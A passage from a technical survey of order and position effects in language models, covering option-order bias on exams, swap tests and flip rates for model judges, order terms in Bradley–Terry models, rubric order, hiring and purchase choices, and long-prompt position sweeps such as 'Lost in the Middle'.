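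Difficulty can't explain every case. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave four small models choices with no correct answer, and its estimate of position bias moved further from zero in all four when they reasoned before choosing. The estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and went from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen's preference changed direction. Reasoning can lead a model to the right answer on an exam wherever it is listed, but these choices had no right answer. The researchers suggest that the models may have used their reasoning to justify a choice that position had already influenced.

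Xu and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Claude 3.7's RStd rose from 6.6 to 18.8 with thinking on, while the share of questions it got completely right stayed at about 38%. DeepSeek-R1's RStd was also high, at 17.4, but o3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5, which also reasoned first, scored between 4.8 and 6.8. A second measure, of how strongly a model avoids certain letters, hardly changed for Claude. All the biomedical and legal questions, more than a third of the total, had 15 options, while those about news, events and toxicity had six or eight. The later letters therefore cover a different mix of subjects from the early ones, so differences in difficulty may have affected the RStd. The study also tested each question in only one order, so it can't show how many answers depended on the order.

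An evaluator has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions to separate the effect of reasoning length from that of difficulty. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did this for general cognitive biases, though not for option order. It gave reasoning models limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and measured how many they used. No model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned more. The same design would work for option order if the evaluator ran every question with its options in every rotation at each limit, and repeated the runs to measure chance variation. The evaluator could also keep the question the same by cutting a chain of reasoning short at several points and asking for an answer each time.

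Until someone has done this for a range of models, the safest reading is that thinking reduces order effects on exams mainly by helping models find the right answer, and that it reduces them much less on questions that are still too hard for the model or have no right answer.

### Options in images and speech

Order effects also appear when a question comes with an image. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, tested 14 vision-language models on three exams and found that the models' answers depended on the order of the options and on whether the image or the text came first.

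In one such test, thinking made a model's answers only slightly more even across the option letters. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), an exam about moral judgments of images, scores a model 0 if its answers are evenly spread over the letters and 1 if they all fall on one letter. InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.278 and its thinking version 0.250, although accuracy rose from 56.4% to 62.2%. The score doesn't adjust for how often each letter is correct, so an uneven answer key could account for part of it.

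In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran fixed-answer tests on six models that accept audio. They used three exams, each in its original form and with the questions and options read aloud. Moving the correct answers changed the accuracy of Phi-4-Multimodal by up to nearly 24 points, and that of three other models by around 5 points.

Models did not always favor or avoid the same option letters in speech as in writing. Voxtral-Mini-3B tended to avoid D when the options were written and to favor it when they were spoken. The shift toward D resembles the human tendency to choose from the end of a spoken list, but the larger Voxtral model avoided A in both formats.

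Removing the labels made GPT-3.5-turbo's answers more even but Phi-4-Multimodal's less even. On the spoken version of MMAU, an exam about sounds, speech and music, Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy fell from 53.1% to 39.4%, and the mismatch between its choices and the answer key became nine times as large. A listener can't look back at a list, so the spoken letters may help the model tell the options apart.

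The original order of MMAU also favors some models over others. Of the 933 questions in the test, 38.3% have their correct answer at A and only 12.6% at D. Phi-4-Multimodal often favors A and avoids D, so part of its score in the original order may come from the uneven placement of correct answers.

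## Testing model judges and model choices by swapping the candidates

Often nobody knows which of two summaries is better, or which of two applicants a company should hire, but a swap test doesn't require a known right answer. The evaluator shows the model the same two candidates in both orders. If the model picks a different candidate each time, something other than the candidates' merits decided at least one of the verdicts.

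### The swap test step by step

1. Choose pairs of candidates that don't refer to each other, and decide whether the judge may declare a tie.
2. Show the judge each pair in both orders, in separate conversations. Keep the labels in place, so that whichever candidate comes first is always "A".
3. Replace the label in each verdict with the candidate's name. A judge that answers "A" both times has chosen two different candidates.
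4. Count the pairs where the same candidate wins in both orders, where the first place wins both times, where the second place wins both times, and where the judge declares a tie in at least one order.
5. Repeat both orders, as with exam questions, to learn how many verdicts change by chance.

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs and may not declare ties:

| Result of the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first place | Verdicts for the second place |
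|---|---|---|---|
| Same candidate wins both times | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| First place wins both times | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| Second place wins both times | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 240 | 160 |

Swapping the candidates changes the verdict on 80 of the 200 pairs, a flip rate of 40%. The first place receives 240 of the 400 verdicts, or 60%, which looks like only a mild preference because each of the 120 stable pairs adds one verdict to each place. If 40 of the contradictory pairs had favored the first place and 40 the second, the first place would have received 50% of the verdicts, and an evaluator who looked only at that share would have missed the 40% flip rate.

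To check whether the judge favors one place, the evaluator compares the 60 pairs with the 20. If neither place had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tests. The R software described in *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* runs an exact test of this kind. The test detects no favored place when the split is 40–40, so it can't replace the flip rate.

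The same is true of the preference fairness score that Shi and colleagues propose, which runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first place to 1 for one that always picks the second. Their formula multiplies the number of contradictory pairs won by each place by that place's share of the contradictions, then takes the difference. With *f* pairs for the first place and *s* for the second, this simplifies:

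(*s*² − *f*²)/(*s* + *f*) = *s* − *f*

For a judge comparing two candidates, the score is therefore the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of pairs. In the example it is (20 − 60)/200 = −0.2, and with a 40–40 split it would be zero.

### How the quality gap affects the flip rate

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that swapping the order of two answers can change a model's verdict. Shi and colleagues then collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on answers from about 40 models. They found that the capable judges' position bias was not due to chance, and that the same judge could favor the first answer on one task and the second on another. The gap in quality between the answers strongly affected the judges' consistency, while answer length had little effect.

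Part of that last result follows from how they measured the gap. They calculated a win rate from the judge's own verdicts, counting each contradictory pair as half a win for each side, and took its distance from 50%. If 40% of the pairs are contradictory, the win rate must lie between 20% and 80%, so the measured gap can't exceed 30 points. If every pair is contradictory, the measured gap is zero, however different the answers are. A judge that often contradicts itself will therefore appear to be comparing similar answers.

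Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoided this problem by controlling where the answers came from. They took 650 questions and gave each one two sets of six answers. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set, and a single model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the hard set. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in a set in both orders, with ties allowed. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two verdicts did not match:

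| Judge | Answers from six models | Six answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Every judge contradicted itself more often on the hard set, which supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion with a better measure of the gap. When Feng and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write the hard answers instead of Gemini, the one judge they retested contradicted itself at nearly the same rate (38.8% and 38.6%), so the difficulty did not come from Gemini's style.

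The rates include some random variation, because each judge saw each order only once, at its default temperature. The figures for people measure something slightly different, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. Some of those mismatches must be ordinary disagreements between two people.

Contradictions also help identify inaccurate judges. On 599 of the questions with known correct preferences, the judges' mismatch rates and error rates had a rank correlation of 0.89.

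A judge can also be inconsistent across pairs, for example by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Feng and colleagues therefore counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the hard set, the average was 4.08. Contradictions between the two orders of the same pair account for at least 3.75 of these changes, since 25% of the 15 pairs were contradictory and each needs at least one change. That leaves at most 0.33 for circular preferences.

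### Recent judges on nearly identical candidates

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs that differed only in where an advertisement appeared in an answer. The most stable judge gave mismatched verdicts on 24.4% of comparisons, and the average was 31.4%. Mismatches were more common when the advertisement had no "sponsored" label (33.9%) than when it had one (28.9%).

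Lech Mazur's LLM Position Bias Benchmark has models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compare them again in the opposite order. @LechMazur (2026) reported at the benchmark's launch in April that, among pairs where a model chose a winner in both orders, the median model flipped to the other story on 45%. The worst, GPT-5.4, flipped on 66%. A judge that tossed a coin would flip on 50%, so chance alone could produce a rate near the median, but not 66%. A judge with no preference between the stories would reach 66% if it chose the same position about 78% of the time.

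These rates are for answers of similar quality, and the same models would flip less often when the quality clearly differs. The rates also don't show which position a model favors.

Ties can make a judge look more consistent than it is. Suppose the judge in the worked example is allowed to declare ties, and does so in at least one order on 60 of the 80 pairs where it had contradicted itself. Only 20 reversals remain among the 140 pairs with a winner in both orders, so the flip rate on decisive pairs falls from 40% to 14%. But if 50 of those 60 pairs are a tie in one order and a win in the other, the verdict still changes on 70 of the 200 pairs, or 35%. An evaluator should report reversals, changes between a win and a tie, and double ties separately.

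*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that forbidding ties also hides how often a judge is indifferent. A judge that picks X 60% of the time may prefer X on 60% of the pairs and Y on 40%. It could also reach 60% by preferring X on only 20% of the pairs, never preferring Y, and splitting its choices evenly on the remaining 80% because it sees no difference.

### Discarding contradictions or calling them ties

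Suppose the pairs in the worked example come from two systems, X and Y, and X wins 90 of the 120 stable pairs. If the evaluator discards the contradictory pairs, X's win rate is 90/120, or 75%. If each of the 80 contradictory pairs counts as a tie, worth half a win to each system, X's win rate is (90 + 40)/200, or 65%. Averaging the verdicts from both orders also gives 65%, because each contradictory pair contributes one win to each system.

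When swapping the candidates reverses a judge's verdict, an evaluator can discard the pair or count it as a tie, worth half a win to each system. Discarding these contradictory pairs leaves the ones the judge could decide, which are usually easier. Counting them as ties keeps every pair but moves the win rate toward 50%, so a less consistent judge will show a smaller difference between the same two systems. If only 20 of 200 pairs are stable and system X wins 15 of them, its win rate is 75% by the first method and 52.5% by the second. An evaluator who reports either figure should also give the number of contradictory pairs.

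Neither method works if the evaluator has only one order, because the contradictions are then invisible.

### Estimating an order term

A Bradley–Terry model estimates a strength for each candidate from the results of many paired comparisons. The probability that candidate *i* beats candidate *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths, *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ. More precisely, this difference is the logarithm of the odds that *i* wins. Davidson and Beaver extended the model in 1977 to include the effect of order. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each judge its own order term, *b*:

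log-odds that *i* wins when shown first = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b*

log-odds that *i* wins when shown second = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b*

*b* is positive when the judge favors the candidate shown first and negative when it favors the one shown second. The difference in strength is the average of the two log-odds, and *b* is half their difference. Suppose a judge picks X over Y 88% of the time when X comes first and 50% when X comes second. The log-odds are about 2 and 0, so the difference in strength and *b* are both about 1. Without the order effect, X would win about 73% of the time.

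The simple average of 88% and 50% is 69%, slightly too low. Cai and colleagues show that such averages generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, because their log-odds don't add up across pairs. The size of the mismatch depends on *b*. Take three candidates with strengths of 2, 1 and 0. If *b* is 1, the averages for neighboring candidates imply that the strongest should beat the weakest 83.3% of the time, and the actual average is 84.2%. If *b* is 3, the implied figure is 60.0% and the actual average is 63.1%. Averaging causes a larger problem by making preferences look weaker. With *b* at 3, a candidate that should beat its neighbor 73% of the time wins only 55% of the averaged verdicts.

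For judges that may declare ties, Ai and colleagues use a version with three outcomes. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the strengths of the candidates in the first and second place, on a scale where all strengths are positive, the outcomes have probabilities in these proportions:

first wins : second wins : tie = *v*₁*e*^δ : *v*₂ : *ν*√(*v*₁*v*₂*e*^δ)

Here *δ* is the advantage of being placed first, and *ν* sets how readily the judge declares a tie. Order has no effect if *δ* is zero, and there are no ties if *ν* is zero.

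An order term can sometimes be estimated even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X. Adding the three log-odds cancels the strengths and leaves 3*b*. Cai and colleagues prove that the comparisons must link all the candidates and contain at least one loop in which the order terms don't cancel. A common design, in which every comparison lists a new system first and an old one second, fails this condition. Raising the strength of all the new systems then has the same effect as raising *b*, so no amount of such data can separate the two. Showing each pair in both orders avoids the problem and doesn't rely on the strengths canceling around a loop.

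Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders. To measure the damage from one-sided data, they then took five order-sensitive judges and kept only 5% of the comparisons in the swapped order. A model that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences. The versions with an order term remained stable, both in this test and when the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

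An evaluator who fits a single order term per judge assumes that the judge always favors the same position by the same amount. If the judge favors the first position on some tasks and the second on others, as Shi and colleagues found, the effects can cancel and leave *b* near zero. This would happen in the 40–40 version of the worked example. The evaluator can estimate a separate term for each task, but should still report the flip rate.

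### The order of scores and criteria in a rubric

A rubric lists the criteria for a judgment, and often describes what each score means. Rubrics can make comparisons more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, mismatches fell by 16.1%. But a judge can be sensitive to the order of the items in a rubric, even when scoring a single answer.

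Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this with six models. They asked for a score from 1 to 5 and listed the five descriptions in ten orders, made by rotating both the ascending and the descending list. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time. These are results for summaries of news articles:

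| Judge | Chose the score listed first | Chose the score listed last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Given the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position and Gemma-3-27B strongly favored the last. Some of the effect may come from the unfamiliar order, as with numerical exam options, so comparing only the ascending and descending lists would be a milder test.

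The order of the scoring criteria also affects a judge's scores. Xu and colleagues asked model judges for several scores at once, such as coherence and fluency, and changed which criterion came first. Order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Averaged over the criteria, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest shift was 0.80 points, in Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion.

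Small shifts in score can change which answer wins. With four candidate answers per question, Xu and colleagues compared the ranking from the usual ascending list with the ranking from an average over all ten orders. The top answer differed on 15–41% of questions. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for a position, changed its top answer on 21–38% of them. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, because two answers often get the same whole-number score and averaging can separate them.

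More reasoning does not reliably help. In pairwise comparisons, Feng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B became more consistent as they raised its reasoning setting from low to high. Xu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge a set of stories with rubrics and computed a chi-squared statistic that is larger when the model's choices are less even. The statistic fell from 151 at the low setting to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

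### Hiring, colors and purchases

If a model chooses between applicants or products, an order effect can decide who gets a job or which company makes a sale. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on pairs of résumés for four professions and pairs of paint colors for a child's room. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and compared options within each level.

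All three models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The quality level at which this preference switched varied. GPT-4o-mini favored the first color in the top two levels, but the first résumé only in the top level. These opposing preferences could largely cancel out when results are pooled over all four levels. At temperature zero, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time within each quality level for colors.

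Yin and colleagues deliberately picked colors that the model did not consistently choose over one another, so the 98% flip rate is not typical. The result matters most for shortlists, where the candidates are often similar.

The order of the applicants influenced GPT-4o-mini's choices more than their gender did. The model chose the applicant in its favored position 93.6% of the time when both had the same gender, and 92.8% of the time when one was a man and the other a woman. It chose women slightly more often overall, at 54.8%. An audit that always listed the man first could not have separated the effect of gender from the effect of order.

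A model may prefer one option even if its choice flips when the order is swapped. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with an option *a* worth 5 and an option *b* worth 5.1, where coming first adds 0.2. Whichever option comes first then wins, although *b* is worth more. If random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction is added to the first option, *a* wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when *b* does. Over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for *b*.

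The researchers looked for such preferences by repeating the color choices at a temperature of 1. Of the 12 combinations of model and quality level, 8 showed a statistically significant preference for one color, far more than the one or so expected by chance. The researchers call a preference fragile if it appears only in repeated sampling because order overrides it at temperature zero. But with enough repetitions even a tiny preference becomes significant, so evaluators should also report how often each option wins. An order effect that overrides the preference matters little if the model would otherwise pick the better applicant 51% of the time, but much more if it would do so 80% of the time.

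With three options, the evaluator needs to test every rotation of the list, because reversing it leaves the middle option in place and so can't reveal a preference for that position. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle color at one quality level, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time at another.

The same design works for a shopping agent, a model that searches for products and buys one. The evaluator rotates the products through the places on the results page and records which product the agent buys and where it was listed. As with search results, the evaluator first has to remove any statement that the page ranks products by relevance or customer rating. An agent may buy without opening every listing. Recording which listings it opened helps separate products it never examined from those it examined and passed over, because the two cases need different remedies.

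### Reading preferences off a model's choices

Researchers also use choices to measure what a model values, and a preference for one position can be mistaken for a value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures attitudes to risk by asking models to choose between two investments. In one example, one investment has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. If the safer investment were always option A, a model that favored A would appear cautious.

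The study assumes that a model values an investment by its expected return μ, minus a penalty for risk:

*V* = μ − β*R*, where *R* = μ² + σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means greater aversion to risk. In the example, a model with β below about 1.67 should choose the riskier investment. For models whose internal scores are available, the study compares the scores of "A" and "B" directly:

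score of A − score of B = α + κ(Δμ − βΔ*R*)

Δμ and Δ*R* are the differences in μ and *R* between the two investments, and κ converts value into the model's scores. The constant α absorbs any fixed preference for the first option, like the order term in a Bradley–Terry model. The study's equation for cases when only a model's choices are available has no such constant, so each pair has to be shown in both orders to balance the positions.

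The study also includes a simple, direct test in which both options are the same investment. A model that ignores position and label should choose each half the time. If a model chooses A 73% of the time, the investments can't explain the difference. An evaluator can test a judge the same way by showing it two copies of one answer, although this measures the bias only when the candidates are exactly equal.

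The models ranked investments consistently and almost never preferred one with a lower return and higher risk than the alternative. But changing an option's position could change how strongly a model preferred it, though this affected the model's choice only when the two options were nearly equal in value. Position effects are therefore more likely to undermine claims about how much a model values something than claims about which of two very different things it prefers.

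### What order effects do to training data

Developers use judges' verdicts to train other models, usually by labeling one answer in each pair as preferred. The answers a judge compares during training often come from a single model, so Feng and colleagues designed their hard set to resemble this use. On that set, even the most consistent judge contradicted itself a quarter of the time.

The effect on the labels depends on how the developer chose the order. If the order is random and the judge sees each pair once, the labels on contradictory pairs, which are 40% of the labels in the worked example, are partly or wholly random. A system that wins 75% of the stable pairs would win only about 65% of all pairs, so the data would understate how much better it is.

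A fixed order does more harm because the errors then favor one system. If the 120 stable pairs split evenly between two systems and the developer always lists the newer one first, the newer system wins 60% of the labels. A reward model trained on these labels to score answers may receive each answer alone, without its position. It can still learn to reward whatever distinguishes the newer system's answers, such as length or tone. A model trained as a judge does receive the position and could learn the bias directly.

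Discarding every contradictory pair removes these labels, but it also removes many of the close comparisons that a good model would learn the most from. If the training method accepts ties, keeping the pairs as ties records that the judge could not tell which answer was better.

How much a biased judge harms the finished model is less certain. Xu and colleagues argue that order alone would change the winner on roughly a quarter of questions when a reward model is trained on rubric scores, but they did not train one. A direct test would be to train two models on the same pairs, one with labels from a single order and one with labels from both orders, and compare their results on questions with known answers.

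## Testing whether it matters where information stands in a long prompt

With each customer's question, a company's support assistant might receive twenty help pages, only one of which has the answer. In a position sweep, an evaluator moves that page through the prompt and keeps everything else the same, to test whether the model uses the page equally well wherever it appears.

### Running a position sweep

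1. Collect questions that a single short passage answers. Ask the model each one with only that passage in the prompt, then with no passage at all.
2. Add other text, the filler, until the prompt reaches a chosen length. Keep the filler, its order and the place of the question fixed.
3. Insert the passage at the start, at the end and at several points in between, and run every question at every position.
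4. Plot accuracy against position, and report the gap between the best and worst positions.

The first step shows how much the passage's position could affect the score, because a model that can answer most of the questions from memory will score well wherever the passage is placed.

As with exam options, comparing different questions at different positions can be misleading. *StepBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the wrong step in a written procedure. Gemini 3 Flash found it 77.0% of the time when it was the last step and 64.9% when it was the first. But the two groups contain different procedures of different lengths, so position may not explain the gap.

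Chance also inflates the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, because that gap can't be negative. Suppose a model answers 500 questions at each of five positions, and between any two positions one answer in ten changes at random between right and wrong. The expected gap is then about 2.3 percentage points even if position has no effect.

### The original U-shaped curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues made this kind of test widely known with *Lost in the Middle* (2024). They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They placed that paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 others that a search system had rated as relevant but that did not contain the answer, and put the question after them.

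Accuracy was usually highest when the answer was at the start or end of the documents and lowest when it was in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the paragraph containing the answer, and 56.1% when it received no documents. With 20 or 30 documents, its accuracy at the worst position was below 56.1%.

The prompt called the documents search results, and the filler was sorted by relevance, so a model had some reason to favor the early documents. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the filler shuffled and told the models that the order was random. The curve was still U-shaped. When they used random Wikipedia passages as filler, every model did better, but position still mattered.

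They also tested simple lookup by giving each model up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asking for the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but the worst accuracy with 300 pairs was 45.6%. Stating the requested identifier both before and after the list brought every model close to 100%. Repeating the question in the same way barely helped with the documents, so a fix for lookup may not help with reading.

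Even then, the shape of the curve differed between models. The smallest Llama 2 model was more accurate only when the information was near the end of the prompt, while the two larger ones were more accurate when it was near either end. Liu and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims a model can use long inputs reliably should show that its accuracy is nearly the same at the best and worst positions.

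### Recent results for documents

Li and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with 20 documents and newer models. They put the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th document, used 500 questions per language, and again placed the question last. The table gives the gap between the best and worst positions in points, without thinking:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
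| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

For the large models, the gaps in English are about the size that chance could produce. But most models did slightly better when the information was at either end of the prompt than in the middle, and chance would not favor the same positions in model after model, so a weak U-shape probably remains.

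Thinking made the DeepSeek models' accuracy more even. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. Without thinking, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of these questions and did not cite the most relevant document in 27.7%.

Other recent results depend on the model and the task. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the document was placed, even when the prompt was almost as long as the model allows. The older Vicuna-7B still performs clearly worse when the information is in the middle of the prompt, but the retraining method in *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) removed this dip. Claude-4.5-haiku's drop in the middle, described earlier, occurred on questions that required inference.

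*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) moved a rule between five places in a file of standing instructions for a coding agent. It found no U-shape (*p* = 0.94), but the experiment could have missed a small one. The study suggests that position may affect a standing rule differently from a fact because no question at the end of the prompt refers back to the rule.

In a deployed system, a search model first selects which documents go into the prompt, and position can affect that selection too. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, found that two common kinds of search model did 15.6% worse on average when the relevant text came later in a passage. Keyword search and the slower models that re-sort the results were less affected. If a search model fails to retrieve a passage, the language model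 never receives it, so an evaluator should test the two stages separately.

Position may also matter less in practice than in a sweep. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues, which found that position bias had only a marginal effect in realistic search-based systems. In these systems, a favorable position can help a misleading passage as much as a useful one.

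### Moving the problem itself

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues moved the whole problem within the prompt, whereas Li and colleagues had moved only a document. They gave nine models school math problems and put each problem either at the end of the prompt or in the middle. The prompts were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long. They filled the rest of the prompt with other math problems with worked solutions, math problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news.

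The table shows how many points of accuracy each model gained or lost at 64,000 tokens when the problem moved from the end to the middle. The last four models are newer releases, for which the study gives no results with prose:

| Model | Solved problems as filler | Unanswered problems as filler | Prose as filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
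| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | |

Three of the four newer models did about equally well at both positions among solved problems, but all four still lost between 18 and 54 points among unanswered ones. Each comparison used only 50 problems per position, so the small differences mean little and some of the larger ones are uncertain. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in the middle of unanswered problems was 76% in the first sample and 90% in a second sample that Zhang and colleagues drew.

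When the models erred in the middle position, they often seem to have answered a filler problem instead. There, 76% of the five older models' errors matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems. At the end, 22% did, mostly by coincidence, because the answers are often small whole numbers. In the shortest prompts with solved problems, every wrong answer that Qwen 2.5-7B gave in the middle position matched the last filler problem, so it had apparently answered the problem just before its response. MiMo-v2-Flash made a different mistake. When the filler problems were unanswered, in prompts of the same length, 77% of its errors matched some filler problem, but only 3% matched the last one.

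Zhang and colleagues then repeated the problem within the prompt. These are results for five of the models at 8,000 tokens, with solved problems as filler for Qwen and unanswered ones for the others:

| Model | End | Middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94% | 40% | 92% | 96% |
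| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |

With an extra copy of the problem at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. This confirms they could solve the problems, but it is weak evidence of how well they handle a problem in the middle, because the extra copy nearly recreates the test with the problem at the end. At 64,000 tokens, the copy was less effective for two of the four models tested, which stayed 10 and 12 points below their accuracy with the problem only at the end.

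When both copies were in the middle, Kimi k2.5 recovered almost completely, even though neither was near the end. A problem that appears twice stands out among problems that appear once, so Kimi's main difficulty may have been identifying which problem to answer. The second copy did not help Qwen.

Science questions gave weaker evidence. All nine models lost between 6 and 40 points in the middle, but only Qwen's loss was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With unanswered science questions as filler, the three models tested also lost 28 to 46 points at the end, compared with a prompt without filler. Comparing only the end with the middle would have missed that loss.

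The study never put the problem at the start, so it can't distinguish a dip in the middle from a steady decline with distance from the end.

### Why the two studies differ

The choice of models does not explain why some tests found gaps of a few points and others found losses of up to 94. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 2.7 points in the English test of Li and colleagues. In the test of Zhang and colleagues, moving the problem among unanswered ones lowered the same model's score by 18 points at 64,000 tokens and 32 points at 8,000, even with thinking turned on. Length is also an unlikely explanation, because the loss was larger in the shorter prompt.

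A more likely explanation is that the studies moved different things. Li and colleagues moved a source of information and left the question at the end, so it was clear what the model had to answer. Zhang and colleagues moved the question, so when it was in the middle, the prompt ended with something else. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes a similar problem with chat history. When the question came before a series of unrelated messages, models tended to answer only the last message.

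Three of the five models tested with prose filler did about equally well with the question in the middle and at the end, so moving the question is not always enough to lower performance. Performance fell most when the filler also contained problems that the model could mistake for its task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that what they call positional sensitivity may partly be interference from these competing problems.

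Li and colleagues used random documents as filler, which are much easier to ignore. Liu and colleagues found that models were more accurate with random filler than with passages chosen for their relevance, so newer models might show larger gaps between positions if the filler were relevant. An evaluator could separate the explanations by running the same models with both kinds of filler, first moving only the evidence and then moving only the question.

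Developers can learn more from the test closer to their application. A search assistant that adds the user's question after the documents is closer to the test by Li and colleagues, while an agent whose original assignment is followed by a long record of messages is closer to the one by Zhang and colleagues.

### What benchmarks and developers report

Standard benchmarks would rarely reveal either pattern in reasoning tasks. Of the 11 long-prompt benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues audited, two make position a main variable, and both mainly test retrieval. They are Needle in a Haystack, which hides a single fact at different depths of a long text, and RULER, a broader set of artificial tasks.

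Two others, BABILong and LongReason, test reasoning with some control of position. BABILong covers position only in an appendix. LongReason compares placing the question before the background text with placing it after, so it would miss a failure in the middle. InfiniteBench controls position in its retrieval tasks but not in its tasks built from real documents. The remaining six, including LongBench and SCROLLS, don't control position at all.

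The researchers also checked what the developers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 had published by May 10, 2026. They looked for seven long-prompt benchmarks in each developer's main results table and found none. By contrast, seven coding and agent benchmarks appeared in 20 of 28 possible places. Four long-prompt results did appear elsewhere, for a base model or for a small model used to test design choices. Adding the missing benchmarks would only partly close the gap, because LongBench is among the seven.

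### How the pattern changes as the window fills

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. A prompt of 32,000 tokens can fill one model's window and only a quarter of another's, so the same length can put very different demands on two models. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, therefore measured length as a share of the window. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, using prompts that filled 6% to 100% of the window. They placed the relevant text first, in the middle or last.

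They measured the dip in the middle by adding its two sides:

dip = (accuracy first − accuracy middle) + (accuracy last − accuracy middle)

If either difference is zero or negative, there is no dip and the score is zero. A model with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 85% has a dip of 20 + 15 = 35 points.

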